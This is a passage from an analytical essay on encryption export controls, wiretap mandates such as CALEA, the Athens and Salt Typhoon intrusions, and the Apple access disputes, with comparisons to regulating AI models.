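Both surveys give minimum counts of products, and neither measures how many people used them. Schneier and colleagues judged quality from marketing material and found fewer foreign products than the 1999 survey did. They also go too far in saying the 1999 survey showed that export controls did nothing to reduce availability, because a count cannot show how many products there would have been without the controls. The 1996 government study found that American software still dominated the world market, and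 that some foreign products were less secure than their labels suggested.

Still, the surveys show that a determined person had many alternative products to choose from. Schneier and colleagues conclude that an access mandate would catch only criminals too careless or lazy to switch, and that the police would probably catch those people anyway, though the claim about the police is a guess. The hope behind Clipper, that criminals would use whatever was convenient, also remained somewhat plausible, since Schneier and colleagues themselves say that American products were the most widely used.

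### The relaxation

The government loosened the controls in steps. In October 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, but kept many of the old conditions. A company could export 56-bit encryption if it promised to develop a key recovery system within two years. The administration dropped this requirement in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that companies could sell encryption with keys of any length to nearly all private customers abroad after a technical review, except in seven countries that it accused of supporting terrorism.

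The new rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000, also made it much easier to publish source code, but they kept some controls. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products before sale, collected reports on exports afterwards, and could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

It is hard to say which pressure on the administration mattered most. American companies were losing business, and the courts were beginning to side with the cryptographers. In Congress, a bill to loosen the controls had 258 co-sponsors, more than half the House, though neither chamber voted on it. The administration announced its main concession seven months before the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Junger*, which is often credited, along with *Bernstein*, for the change in policy.

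### The weak encryption of 2015

In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which exploited the old export-grade encryption that many web servers still supported. When a browser connects to a secure site, it lists the kinds of encryption it can use. An attacker between the two could change that list to request an export-grade key. The server would reply with a 512-bit key for RSA, a public-key method, and browsers with a particular bug accepted it even though they had asked for a stronger one. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that officials had once considered such keys strong enough for everyday use but weak enough for the US government to break.

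By 2015 almost anyone could break export-grade RSA keys. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography*, put the price of factoring a server's export key, which means finding the two prime numbers behind it, at $100. The attacker could then impersonate the server. On 3 March 2015, 36.7% of the secure web servers that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade RSA. This fell to 6.5% a week later and 1.8% by March 2016. In the days after the attack was announced, about 18% of 1.2 million page loads on a test site came from vulnerable browsers, though the visitors were not a representative sample and some came more than once.

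Logjam followed two months after FREAK and exploited 512-bit keys in Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a shared key. Threatpost later quoted Adrian's estimate that about 1% of servers still supported the export version. These figures count vulnerable servers, whether or not anyone attacked them. An attacker also had to be on the network between the server and its visitor.

Clinton-era officials weakened encryption for foreigners, but the weak modes became part of software that everyone used, so Americans were exposed too. Nobody had planned for this harm, which appeared long after the policy ended. Safeguards in AI models are unlikely to cause the same problem. Servers kept the weak modes to communicate with old browsers, but a model does not have to be compatible with a weaker copy of itself.

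### Export law and model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule, from the Commerce Department bureau that had once run the encryption controls, required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The rule did not cover models whose weights the developer had published, or closed models no better than the best open one, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

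The bureau judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It also considered availability, which the State Department had not been required to do for encryption, because there is little point in controlling a model when anyone can download an equally capable one. As open models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed ones. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers trained on American-controlled hardware, unless they published them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that this gave countries that wanted to escape the controls a reason to release their models openly. The rule never had these effects, because in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

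On 12 June 2026, after reports that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that administration's Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationalities, so it turned both models off for everyone, which it could do only because it hosted them. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to further safeguards.

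*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foreign Policy In Focus, compares the order with the encryption controls. Chips are heavy objects made by a few manufacturers, and limits on chipmaking machines have slowed China down. A trained model is a file anyone can send in seconds, so the essay concludes that controlling one is unfeasible. This seems right about published weights but too strong as a general claim. PGP was a file too, but it spread because Zimmermann gave it away. The NSA's Skipjack cipher was also just mathematics, yet it stayed secret until the agency chose to publish it.

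Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, doubt that even the chip controls have worked, because Chinese models caught up during three years of tightening restrictions. But China may have narrowed the gap more slowly than it would have with unlimited chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser also note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the day after the order to Anthropic and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the order can have affected only the release's timing and marketing.

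Khawam (2026) takes a position between the two in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Developers lose control of their weights when they publish them, but export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For an open-weight model, those chokepoints have to come before release, when the developer still needs chips to train the model and has the only copy.

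## Wiretap-ready telephone networks, from 1994 to Salt Typhoon

Phone companies own the switches, the machines that connect calls from one line to another. Congress relied on that control in October 1994, eight months after the Clinton administration adopted the Clipper standard, when it passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA). The law requires phone companies to build their networks so that police can intercept calls when they have legal authority. Unlike Clipper, CALEA was compulsory, and it is still in force.

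Congress wanted police to remain able to tap phones as digital equipment and mobile phones changed how calls travelled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*.

### What a carrier has to build

CALEA covers telecommunications carriers, meaning companies such as mobile operators that are paid to carry calls or data for the public. It excludes private networks and "information services", such as file storage, electronic publishing and messaging software.

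A carrier must be able to intercept one subscriber's communications as they happen, without picking up anyone else's. It must also be able to supply call-identifying information, such as who called whom, when this is reasonably available. The police must be able to receive all of this at their own premises. The carrier must do this unobtrusively and protect the privacy of everyone the wiretap order doesn't cover.

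Section 105 of the act requires a carrier's employee to activate any tap on the carrier's premises, with a court order or other lawful authority, so the police can't switch one on themselves. The police also can't dictate the design of a network or veto a new service. A carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant, and anyone who thinks the standard is inadequate can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to set another. The FBI and its opponents soon filed rival petitions with the commission, which responded in April 1998, according to CDT (2009).

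Congress also excused carriers from decrypting anything a customer had encrypted, unless the carrier had supplied the encryption and had the information needed to decrypt it. A carrier can therefore sell end-to-end encryption as long as it doesn't keep the keys. The exemption would have covered the DES boxes that AT&T recalled to make way for Clipper, because AT&T made the boxes but didn't have the keys to its customers' calls.

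The act authorised $500 million for the four fiscal years from 1995 to 1998. For equipment installed by the start of 1995, the government had to either pay the reasonable cost of modifying it or treat the carrier as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. Carriers generally paid for newer equipment themselves, but they could ask the FCC to rule that compliance was not reasonably achievable. In deciding, the commission had to consider the effect on phone bills and competition. The act's main duties did not take effect until four years after it passed.

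### Why it passed when Clipper failed

Clipper depended on millions of people choosing to buy a phone with a government key in it. CALEA instead applied to a limited number of companies that the government already licensed and regulated, and their customers didn't have to choose anything. Foreign alternatives hardly mattered either, since someone in Ohio could buy German encryption software but not German local phone service.

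Customers also couldn't tamper with the wiretap mechanism. Blaze could defeat Clipper's escrow because it relied on the user's device to send the police a copy of the key. A wiretap in a switch doesn't rely on the user's device, so altering the handset doesn't disable it. Customers can still encrypt a call before it reaches the switch, but Congress had accepted that.

Government money and the act's narrow scope probably also helped it pass. Carriers had less reason to fight a duty that the government would help pay for and that they could meet with their own technical standards. People who had opposed Clipper could see that the act left encryption alone and mostly didn't cover the internet. These concessions are in the text of the law, but we can't tell from it which of them won the votes.

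CALEA's scope later widened somewhat. In March 2004 a group of law enforcement agencies asked the FCC to apply the act to newer technologies (Figliola 2008, *Digital Surveillance*). The act allowed the commission to include a service that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. In August 2005 the FCC used this clause to cover broadband companies that run their own lines and internet telephone services that connect with ordinary phones. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2006. The government had promised to pay mainly for equipment from before 1995, so the newly covered companies could expect to bear most of the cost.

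Messaging software remained outside CALEA, so a person who wants to avoid a wiretap under the law can use Signal on the same phone, over the same carrier's network. For ordinary calls, though, the law seems to have done what Congress wanted, judging by the 2010 wiretap figures that Blaze cited. Those figures don't show how many of the taps depended on CALEA.

### Athens, 2004 and 2005

Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, used switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs what happened to those switches from testimony to a parliamentary inquiry and other records.

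Ericsson handled lawful wiretaps with two pieces of software. One ran in the switch and copied a chosen phone's calls to a line that the police used. The other gave the phone company's staff a screen for entering court orders and kept a record of them. An auditor could compare the taps in the switch with the recorded orders and find any tap that lacked one. In early 2003 Vodafone installed an upgrade that included the copying software, but it had not bought the management software, so it had no normal way to use or supervise the wiretapping function in its switches. Schneier (2006), in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that operators had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars to activate the feature.

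The intruders activated it without paying. In early August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, they installed their own software on three switches. Ericsson had designed the switches to accept changes while running, because restarting one would cut off calls. The intruders used this feature to alter 29 of about 1,760 blocks of code. Their software started taps without going through the management software. When a target made or received a call, the switch sent a copy of the conversation to one of 14 mobile phones that the intruders had registered.

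They tapped about a hundred phones belonging to Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis, his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, senior naval staff, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy. Vodafone encrypted calls on the radio link between a phone and the nearest base station but not inside its core network, so the intruders had no encryption to break.

To hide their work, they kept the list of tapped numbers in memory that the rest of the switch had no record of, and apparently altered the command that listed running programs so that it left theirs out. Typing six spaces after an innocuous command stopped the switch from logging what they did.

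On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally blocked text messages from another operator. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers found the tapped numbers in a stored copy of the switch's memory, along with a program equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code, and warned Vodafone on 4 March. Four days later Vodafone's chief executive ordered staff to remove the program. This almost certainly alerted the intruders and took away the police's chance to locate the 14 phones. Vodafone later wiped access logs during an upgrade and threw away visitors' sign-in books. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

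Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who was responsible. One theory was that insiders at Vodafone or at a Greek contractor that wrote software for Ericsson did it, and another was that an American intelligence agency did. They also do not know how many calls anyone listened to or recorded.

The case is less direct evidence against access mandates than people sometimes assume. The Greek decree on interception procedures took effect only on 10 March 2005, two days after the order to remove the intruders' software, and Vodafone ordered the full interception system that October. Vodafone already had the copying function because Ericsson had shipped it. Ericsson presumably built the function for phone companies whose governments expected them to be able to wiretap. If so, those governments' demands created a risk in Greece.

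The complete system and its audit trail might have made Vodafone safer, but the intruders kept their list of targets separate from the official one, so a routine comparison could easily have missed them. A rule like section 105 would not have stopped them. It governs when the carrier's employees may start a tap, but people who control the switch's software can start one without asking any employee.

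### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had broken into American internet providers. That November, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed in a joint statement that the intruders had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The FBI (2025) repeated all three findings the following April, when it asked the public for tips.

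The reported number of victims has grown. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) reported that the campaign had hit at least eight American communications companies and affected dozens of countries. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) gave a figure of at least nine such companies over two years, and reported that the intruders had reached the systems these companies use to handle legal access requests. By August 2026, the figure in SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) was hundreds of companies of all kinds. T-Mobile caught its intruders early. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Washington state and cut the cable of a compromised system.

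According to the FCC, the intruders got in through known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and did not need any secret ones. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports a similar account from two former officials. Both said the hackers did not break in through SS7, an old protocol that phone networks use to communicate with one another, though one said they had used it for some early reconnaissance.

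This makes it unlikely that CALEA let the intruders in, although some critics of access mandates imply that it did. The FBI and CISA did not say in either of their announcements that the intruders used wiretap equipment to listen to calls. Phone companies would also keep call records for billing without CALEA, so the mandate isn't to blame for the theft of those records. The evidence does suggest that systems for court-ordered surveillance held additional data worth stealing. A foreign intelligence service that knew whose communications the courts had opened to surveillance could work out which of its agents the FBI suspected. This is an inference about why the data would be valuable, and no official has publicly confirmed that China used it this way.

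In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. They could follow this advice because Congress had left customers' encryption and messaging software out of CALEA. If Congress had extended the mandate to messaging apps, officials would have had fewer secure ways to communicate when hackers breached the phone networks.

### Who has to guard the wiretaps

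The intrusions started an argument over whether CALEA also requires carriers to keep spies out. In January 2025, five days before the Biden administration ended, the FCC ruled that it does. Section 105 allows interception only with lawful authority, so the commission reasoned that carriers must prevent any other interception, whoever does it. It said carriers were unlikely to comply without basic precautions, such as changing default passwords and requiring two-factor authentication. They would have to do this across the whole company, because someone who breaks into an office computer can reach the surveillance systems from there.

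Three industry associations asked the commission to reconsider, and in November 2025, under a new chairman, it voted two to one to rescind the ruling. It also dropped proposed rules that would have required security plans from a much wider range of companies. The majority argued that the FCC can enforce CALEA only through formal rules, that section 105 covers a carrier's switching premises, not its whole network, and that "interception" means capturing communications in transit, not copying stored data. It preferred cooperation, since carriers had agreed to patch equipment faster and share more information about threats. The three associations welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), saying that companies needed agility to respond to attacks. Gomez dissented, arguing in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that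 companies have few incentives to fix the weaknesses that Salt Typhoon exploited.

The majority's reading of the statute is plausible, since section 105 mentions switching premises. On security, the January ruling was more convincing, because Salt Typhoon got in through ordinary, neglected weaknesses. Federal law now requires carriers to build a wiretapping capability, but much of the defense of the surrounding network depends on voluntary promises and a patchwork of other rules.

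Law enforcement agencies also have to protect intercepted data once carriers deliver it. On 17 February 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps. The network held data from electronic surveillance and personal information about people under investigation. In March, the Justice Department classified the breach as a "major incident", a legal category for breaches likely to harm national security or other American interests. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) reports that the intruders had exploited the infrastructure of an internet provider's vendor.

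The notice to Congress did not identify the attacker, but TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a 'Major Incident'* (2026) links the breach to China. According to HSToday's *FBI Labels China-Linked Hack of Surveillance System a "Major Cyber Incident"*, the system processed orders that let investigators record whom a phone contacts. The FBI would need such a system even without CALEA, so the breach is better evidence about the danger of collecting surveillance data than about the mandate.

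The networks also had wider weaknesses. In August 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a House investigation had found three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and data centre space in the United States. One of their networks appeared in the routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. That doesn't show that the carrier took part, since internet traffic often crosses networks without their owners' knowledge.

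In November, Gallagher revealed that CISA had for four years withheld a report it had commissioned, which warned in June 2022 that outsiders could easily compromise American phone networks from anywhere in the world. Senator Ron Wyden said that publishing it would have given Congress ample time to set security standards and prevent the intrusions. That seems optimistic, because Congress rarely acts quickly. Nextgov reported that the intrusions lasted two years, which would mean they began at about the time CISA received the report.

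### Whom such a law can reach

CALEA could work because a carrier keeps running its network after the law passes. The government can tell the carrier to change its switches, take it to court if it refuses, and serve each wiretap order on someone able to carry it out. Providers of hosted models and cloud companies that rent out computing power are in the same position in AI.

Nobody is in that position when a person runs downloaded weights on their own machine. Cloud companies are a partial exception, because many users would have to rent the hardware that the largest open-weight models need. A law could require those companies to check who their large customers are, but it would miss anyone who owns enough chips.

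Congress dealt with a similar limit in 1994 when it excused carriers from decrypting communications they had no keys to. By the same logic, an AI developer would be responsible for the model on its own servers but not for what other people do to their copies. A law could still require more of the developer before release, but that would regulate product design, and CALEA's record can't show whether the design would withstand someone trying to undo it.

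The history of wiretap mandates is more useful for hosted models, including for what it shows about security risks. A law requiring providers to store suspicious users' conversations for the authorities would create a collection that foreign spies would want, much like the wiretap data that Salt Typhoon copied. A duty to refuse dangerous requests would not require such a collection.

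## Orders to Apple, from San Bernardino to the British iCloud notice

CALEA covers the companies that carry calls. It does not require phone makers to be able to unlock the devices they sell, so when the FBI could not open an iPhone in a terrorism case, it asked a court to use a general law from 1789 to make Apple help. Apple later received a British order that had a clearer basis in statute and, by most accounts, applied to Apple's customers worldwide.

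### The San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a gunfight with police the same day. Investigators found Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5c. The county that employed him owned the phone and agreed to a search, but nobody knew the passcode. The phone imposed increasing delays after wrong guesses, and Farook might have set it to erase its data after ten. Apple had given the FBI his iCloud backups, but the latest was six weeks old. County staff had then reset the iCloud password at the FBI's request, which prevented the phone from making a new one.

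On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a special version of the iPhone's operating system. It would turn off the erase function, remove the added delays and let the FBI enter passcodes from a computer. The FBI could not write this software itself because iPhones run only operating systems that carry Apple's digital signature. The processor would still need about 80 milliseconds to check each guess:

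| Passcode | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes |
| Six digits | 1 million | 22 hours |
| Six lower-case letters and digits | 2.2 billion | 5.5 years |

The order relied on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court used the act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden on it was and whether the FBI could manage without its help.

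Apple replied that the telephone company had only needed to use equipment it already owned, while Apple would have to write new software, which it estimated would take six to ten people up to four weeks. It also argued that Congress had chosen in CALEA not to impose such a duty and, citing *Bernstein*, that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. The FBI stressed that the software would work on only one phone and would never have to leave Apple's premises.

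The FBI was probably right that the software could be limited to one phone. It could check the phone's identity numbers before running, and anyone who altered it to fit another phone would invalidate Apple's signature. But Apple had the better argument about later orders. It objected to at least eleven All Writs Act orders in 2015 and 2016, and a win for the FBI would have encouraged many more. Apple would then have routinely signed software to attack its own products, with more chances for a mistake or a theft each time.

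No higher court settled the dispute. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn sided with Apple in a drug case, but that decision did not bind the court in California. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government said an outside party had shown it another way into the phone, and a week later it withdrew the request. In 2021 The Washington Post identified the outside party as Azimuth Security, a small Australian company, and put the price at $900,000. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's technical units had communicated poorly, and that around the time the government went to court, one unit knew of a contractor who was most of the way to a solution.

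### Hacking phones and infiltrating phone networks

Azimuth's work is an example of lawful hacking, in which investigators with legal authority exploit an existing flaw in a suspect's device. The manufacturer doesn't have to build anything, and the expense discourages the police from using the method on everyone.

Levy and Robinson (2018), in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, object that police could rely on hacking only if they kept a stock of unrepaired flaws. Governments are under pressure to report such flaws so that companies can fix them for everyone. They also expect that heavy reliance on hacking would feed a shady market in flaws, open to anyone with money. The San Bernardino case supports their first point, since the FBI did not tell Apple how the contractor had opened the phone. But an access mandate also exposes ordinary users by adding a new way in.

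European police used hacking on a much larger scale against EncroChat, which sold encrypted phones by subscription, largely to criminals. In spring 2020 French and Dutch investigators got into its servers in northern France and used them to install software on the phones. The software copied messages directly from the phones, so encrypting them in transit did not protect them. By June 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests worldwide and close to €900 million in seized or frozen assets.

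The FBI went further with Anom, an encrypted phone service that it secretly controlled. An informant who was developing the product offered it to the bureau and sold it through people criminals trusted. Every message went to the police along with the means to decrypt it, much as every Clipper call carried an encrypted copy of its own key, but Anom's customers didn't know this. When the FBI and its partners ended the operation in June 2021, they had about 27 million messages from some 12,000 phones, and they announced more than 800 arrests.

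These results are impressive, though the arrest totals include people the police might have caught anyway. Defence lawyers objected that the police had collected messages from nearly every EncroChat user without suspecting each one, and that France kept the method secret, so defendants could not test whether the evidence was reliable. British and German courts still admitted such evidence. With Anom, the FBI was in effect supplying criminals with a working product. For legal reasons, it left messages from phones in the United States to the Australian police, who checked them only for threats to life.

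Infiltration suits a network whose customers are mostly criminals, but that reasoning could not justify copying every message on WhatsApp. Infiltration also depends on a supplier or server that the police can get into. Someone who runs downloaded model weights on an offline computer needs neither, though they may still have to buy materials or contact accomplices, which the police can investigate.

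### The listener that nobody sees

Levy and Robinson wrote their essay while they were technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, where Levy worked in the part that protects British networks. They set out six principles for access to encrypted services. The government should seek access only when it has a legitimate need and legal authority, and it should not expect to succeed every time. Investigators should adapt as technology changes. No system should give a government unrestricted access to users' data or fundamentally change how much users must trust the provider. The government should also be open about how access works. They called a global key escrow system under government control "a catastrophically dumb solution".

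Their alternative relies on the provider's role in introducing users to one another. In an end-to-end encrypted chat, each phone encrypts its messages with keys for the other participants, and it usually gets the list of participants from the provider. Under a warrant, the provider could add an investigator to the list and suppress the usual notice that someone has joined. The users' phones would then encrypt every message for the investigator too. Levy and Robinson compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone lines. They stressed that an employee of the provider should take part in each request, to limit the scale of such access.

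This proposal is better than Clipper in one important respect, because nobody has to store a key that opens everyone's old messages. Landau (2018), in *Exceptional Access*, praised the principles but argued that the proposal broke them. Users of an encrypted app rely on it to show who is in the conversation. To add a silent listener, the provider has to hide how the app works or make it show a false list, and either would change how much users can trust it. She also disputed the claim that the method leaves encryption alone, because the phones would have to agree on keys in a more complicated way, with more room for error.

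Landau pointed to the Guardian's mistaken report that WhatsApp had a back door. The report alarmed journalists and human rights workers, and some considered moving to less secure services. Experts could correct the story quickly because WhatsApp had published how its system worked. A provider with a real silent listener in its app could not have reassured anyone in that way.

In May 2019, 47 signatories, 23 of them civil society organisations, rejected the proposal in an open letter (Franklin and Thompson, 2019, *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal*). The companies that signed included Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp (Meyer, 2019, *British Spies Tried to End Tech’s Encryption Debate*).

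Levy and Robinson also doubted that criminals would leave a popular service just because they learned the police could access it. Evidence from criminal phone networks suggests that committed criminals do leave. Anom had about 3,000 active users before the police broke into a rival, Sky ECC, in early 2021, and about 9,000 a few months later. But those users were already paying for special phones, and a drug dealer who uses the same app as everyone else may be less careful.

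### The notice and the feature it threatened

Britain already had a law that could compel a company to provide access. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. An independent judge must approve it. Under regulations from 2018, a notice can require a company to be able to remove encryption it has applied itself, where practicable. The notice only creates the capability, and investigators still need a warrant or other authority to read someone's data. CALEA, by contrast, excuses a carrier from decrypting communications when it doesn't have the keys.

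The British dispute concerns iCloud, where Apple stores customers' backups and files. Under the standard settings, Apple holds the keys to much of this data and can hand it over in readable form. An optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the keys on the user's devices. Apple lists ten kinds of data that are end-to-end encrypted only when the feature is on, including backups, photos, notes and files in iCloud Drive. Another fifteen, such as health data and saved passwords, are end-to-end encrypted for everyone.

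Backups matter most to investigators. Levy and Robinson had suggested that police who could not open a seized phone might turn to its cloud backup, as the FBI had done in Farook's case. Apple's messaging service is end-to-end encrypted, but a standard iCloud backup can contain the key to a person's stored messages. Advanced Data Protection removes this route to the messages. Levy and Robinson also thought that companies should not knowingly remove access "where there's no real customer benefit". Advanced Data Protection did benefit customers, because someone who broke into Apple's servers could no longer read their backups.

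On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice in January. According to the summary of the story in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), the notice required a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, including that of users in other countries. The newspaper predicted that Apple would stop offering encrypted storage in Britain rather than break its promises to users, but that this would not satisfy the demand for access to the material of users abroad.

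Two weeks later, on 21 February, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain, so new users there could no longer turn it on. AppleInsider described this as technically complying with the law without building a back door. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, likewise says Apple appears to have effectively complied. That seems right for British customers, since Apple can read the ten kinds of data if it holds the keys. But if the notice also covered users outside Britain who still had the feature, withdrawing it in Britain would not have been full compliance.

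Even in Britain the withdrawal is incomplete. Apple cannot turn the feature off for people who had already turned it on, because it doesn't have their keys. It has said they will have to turn it off themselves to keep using their accounts. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple had still not set a deadline by late November 2026, 21 months after the withdrawal.

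British customers lost the option of stronger protection for their backups, whether or not the police were interested in them. They went back to the protection that most iCloud users already had, so Apple did not create a new weakness for them. Someone determined to keep the police out could back up an iPhone to a computer or use another encrypted storage service.

### Washington objects

American politicians reacted within weeks. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote on 25 February 2025 that a demand for a back door to Americans' data would be "a clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. President Trump told the Spectator that he had told the British they could not do this, and compared the demand to what one hears about China. Five members of Congress from both parties urged openness in a letter to the tribunal that was to hear Apple's challenge.

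In July the Financial Times quoted a British official as saying the Home Office would basically have to back down. Gabbard announced on 19 August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* notes that the new order reportedly applied only to "British users", a phrase that could mean citizens, residents or anyone in the country. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, also describes a second order limited to British customers, but dates it to July.

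American pressure probably narrowed the order's scope, but it did not end the demand. Gabbard's announcement fits both the British officials' earlier comments and the narrower order that followed. Two senior British figures told the Financial Times that the US government was no longer pressing them to withdraw the order, which suggests that it had objected mainly to the order's effect on Americans.

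Privacy International argues that a narrower order still endangers people everywhere, because a weakness made for some users can be exploited against others. Whether such an order would endanger people elsewhere depends on what Apple has to do. Keeping British accounts on standard protection need not affect an account in Canada. But if Apple had to build a way to extract keys from devices that use Advanced Data Protection, the code might well ship worldwide as part of an operating system.

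### The argument over secrecy

Apple challenged the first notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Secretary wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, and asked the tribunal not to list the hearing publicly. The judges, Singh and Johnson, refused, writing that a wholly secret hearing would be "a truly extraordinary step". In April 2025 they allowed the parties' names and the subject of the case to be published, but did not say whether a notice existed.

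The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim in October 2025 because of a change in circumstances, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group that has its own case with Privacy International, announced the new claim in August. Ministers still said they could neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. The three judges recorded that The Times had cited Home Office sources as confirming the order (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). They inferred that the government had authorised briefings to the press (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). The government had also let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general, though not Congress. The judges noted that anyone could find out whether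 the notice existed by asking Google's chatbot (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

Courts normally defer heavily to ministers on national security, so the government's evidence must have been weak. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the Home Office said it had investigated the press reports without finding a source, but gave no details. It also offered no assessment that the April 2025 disclosures had done any harm. The judges did accept that publishing all the material in the case would damage national security, and they postponed deciding how much of the notice's content they could reveal.

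The tribunal did not decide whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the tribunal can hear two of them entirely in public. One is whether the power extends to interception outside the United Kingdom. The other is whether the government can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. If the government can't, a company might be free to design a product whose keys it never holds. Apple also argues that the notice interferes with people's rights more than its purpose requires.

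### The government's case

After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals must not operate beyond the reach of the law. The spokesperson argued that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the same should apply online. Apple had helped the police for years, according to the spokesperson, and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson also said that elected governments and independent judges should make such decisions, and that they should not be made "in the boardrooms of technology companies".

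This is a reasonable argument about who should decide. Apple is not accountable to British voters, and until it introduced Advanced Data Protection a few years ago it could read any customer's backup in response to a lawful demand. The comparison with a house search is weaker, because searching one house doesn't make the neighbours' locks easier to open. A company that must be able to read any customer's backup has to keep keys that a thief could also use.

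The government also fell short of the standard its own experts had proposed. Levy and Robinson wanted transparency and outside review, partly because they expected the details of any access system to become public anyway. The Home Office refused for nearly two years to admit that the notice existed. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security, told Martin that a notice that can take an encryption service away from millions of people should not have the same secrecy as a live police operation.

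### Australia, Canada and the European Union

Australia passed a similar law, the Assistance and Access Act, in December 2018. The government can ask a company for voluntary help, order it to use an ability it already has, or order it to build a new one. It may not require a "systemic weakness", which the act defines as one affecting a whole class of technology rather than only the devices or services of a particular target. Under the act, building a new ability to decrypt, or making encryption less effective in general, also counts as systemic. Read strictly, this would rule out an order like the one the Washington Post described. A silent listener in one suspect's chats is harder to classify, because only the suspect's conversations would be affected but every copy of the app might need the code. It is unclear how an Australian court would rule. In the act's first years, the police agencies'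 public reports recorded mostly voluntary requests and no orders to build anything.

Canada's government proposed comparable powers in June 2025 in Bill C-2, which would have let it order online services to develop ways of giving investigators access. Like the Australian act, the bill excused companies from introducing a systemic vulnerability. That October the government moved many of the bill's border and immigration measures into a separate bill without the access powers. The European Commission published a plan for police access to data the same month that Bill C-2 was proposed. The Commission promised a study of technologies for reaching encrypted data, but the plan placed no duty on companies. Britain and the EU have also considered scanning mandates, which raise different problems.

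### Withdrawing a product

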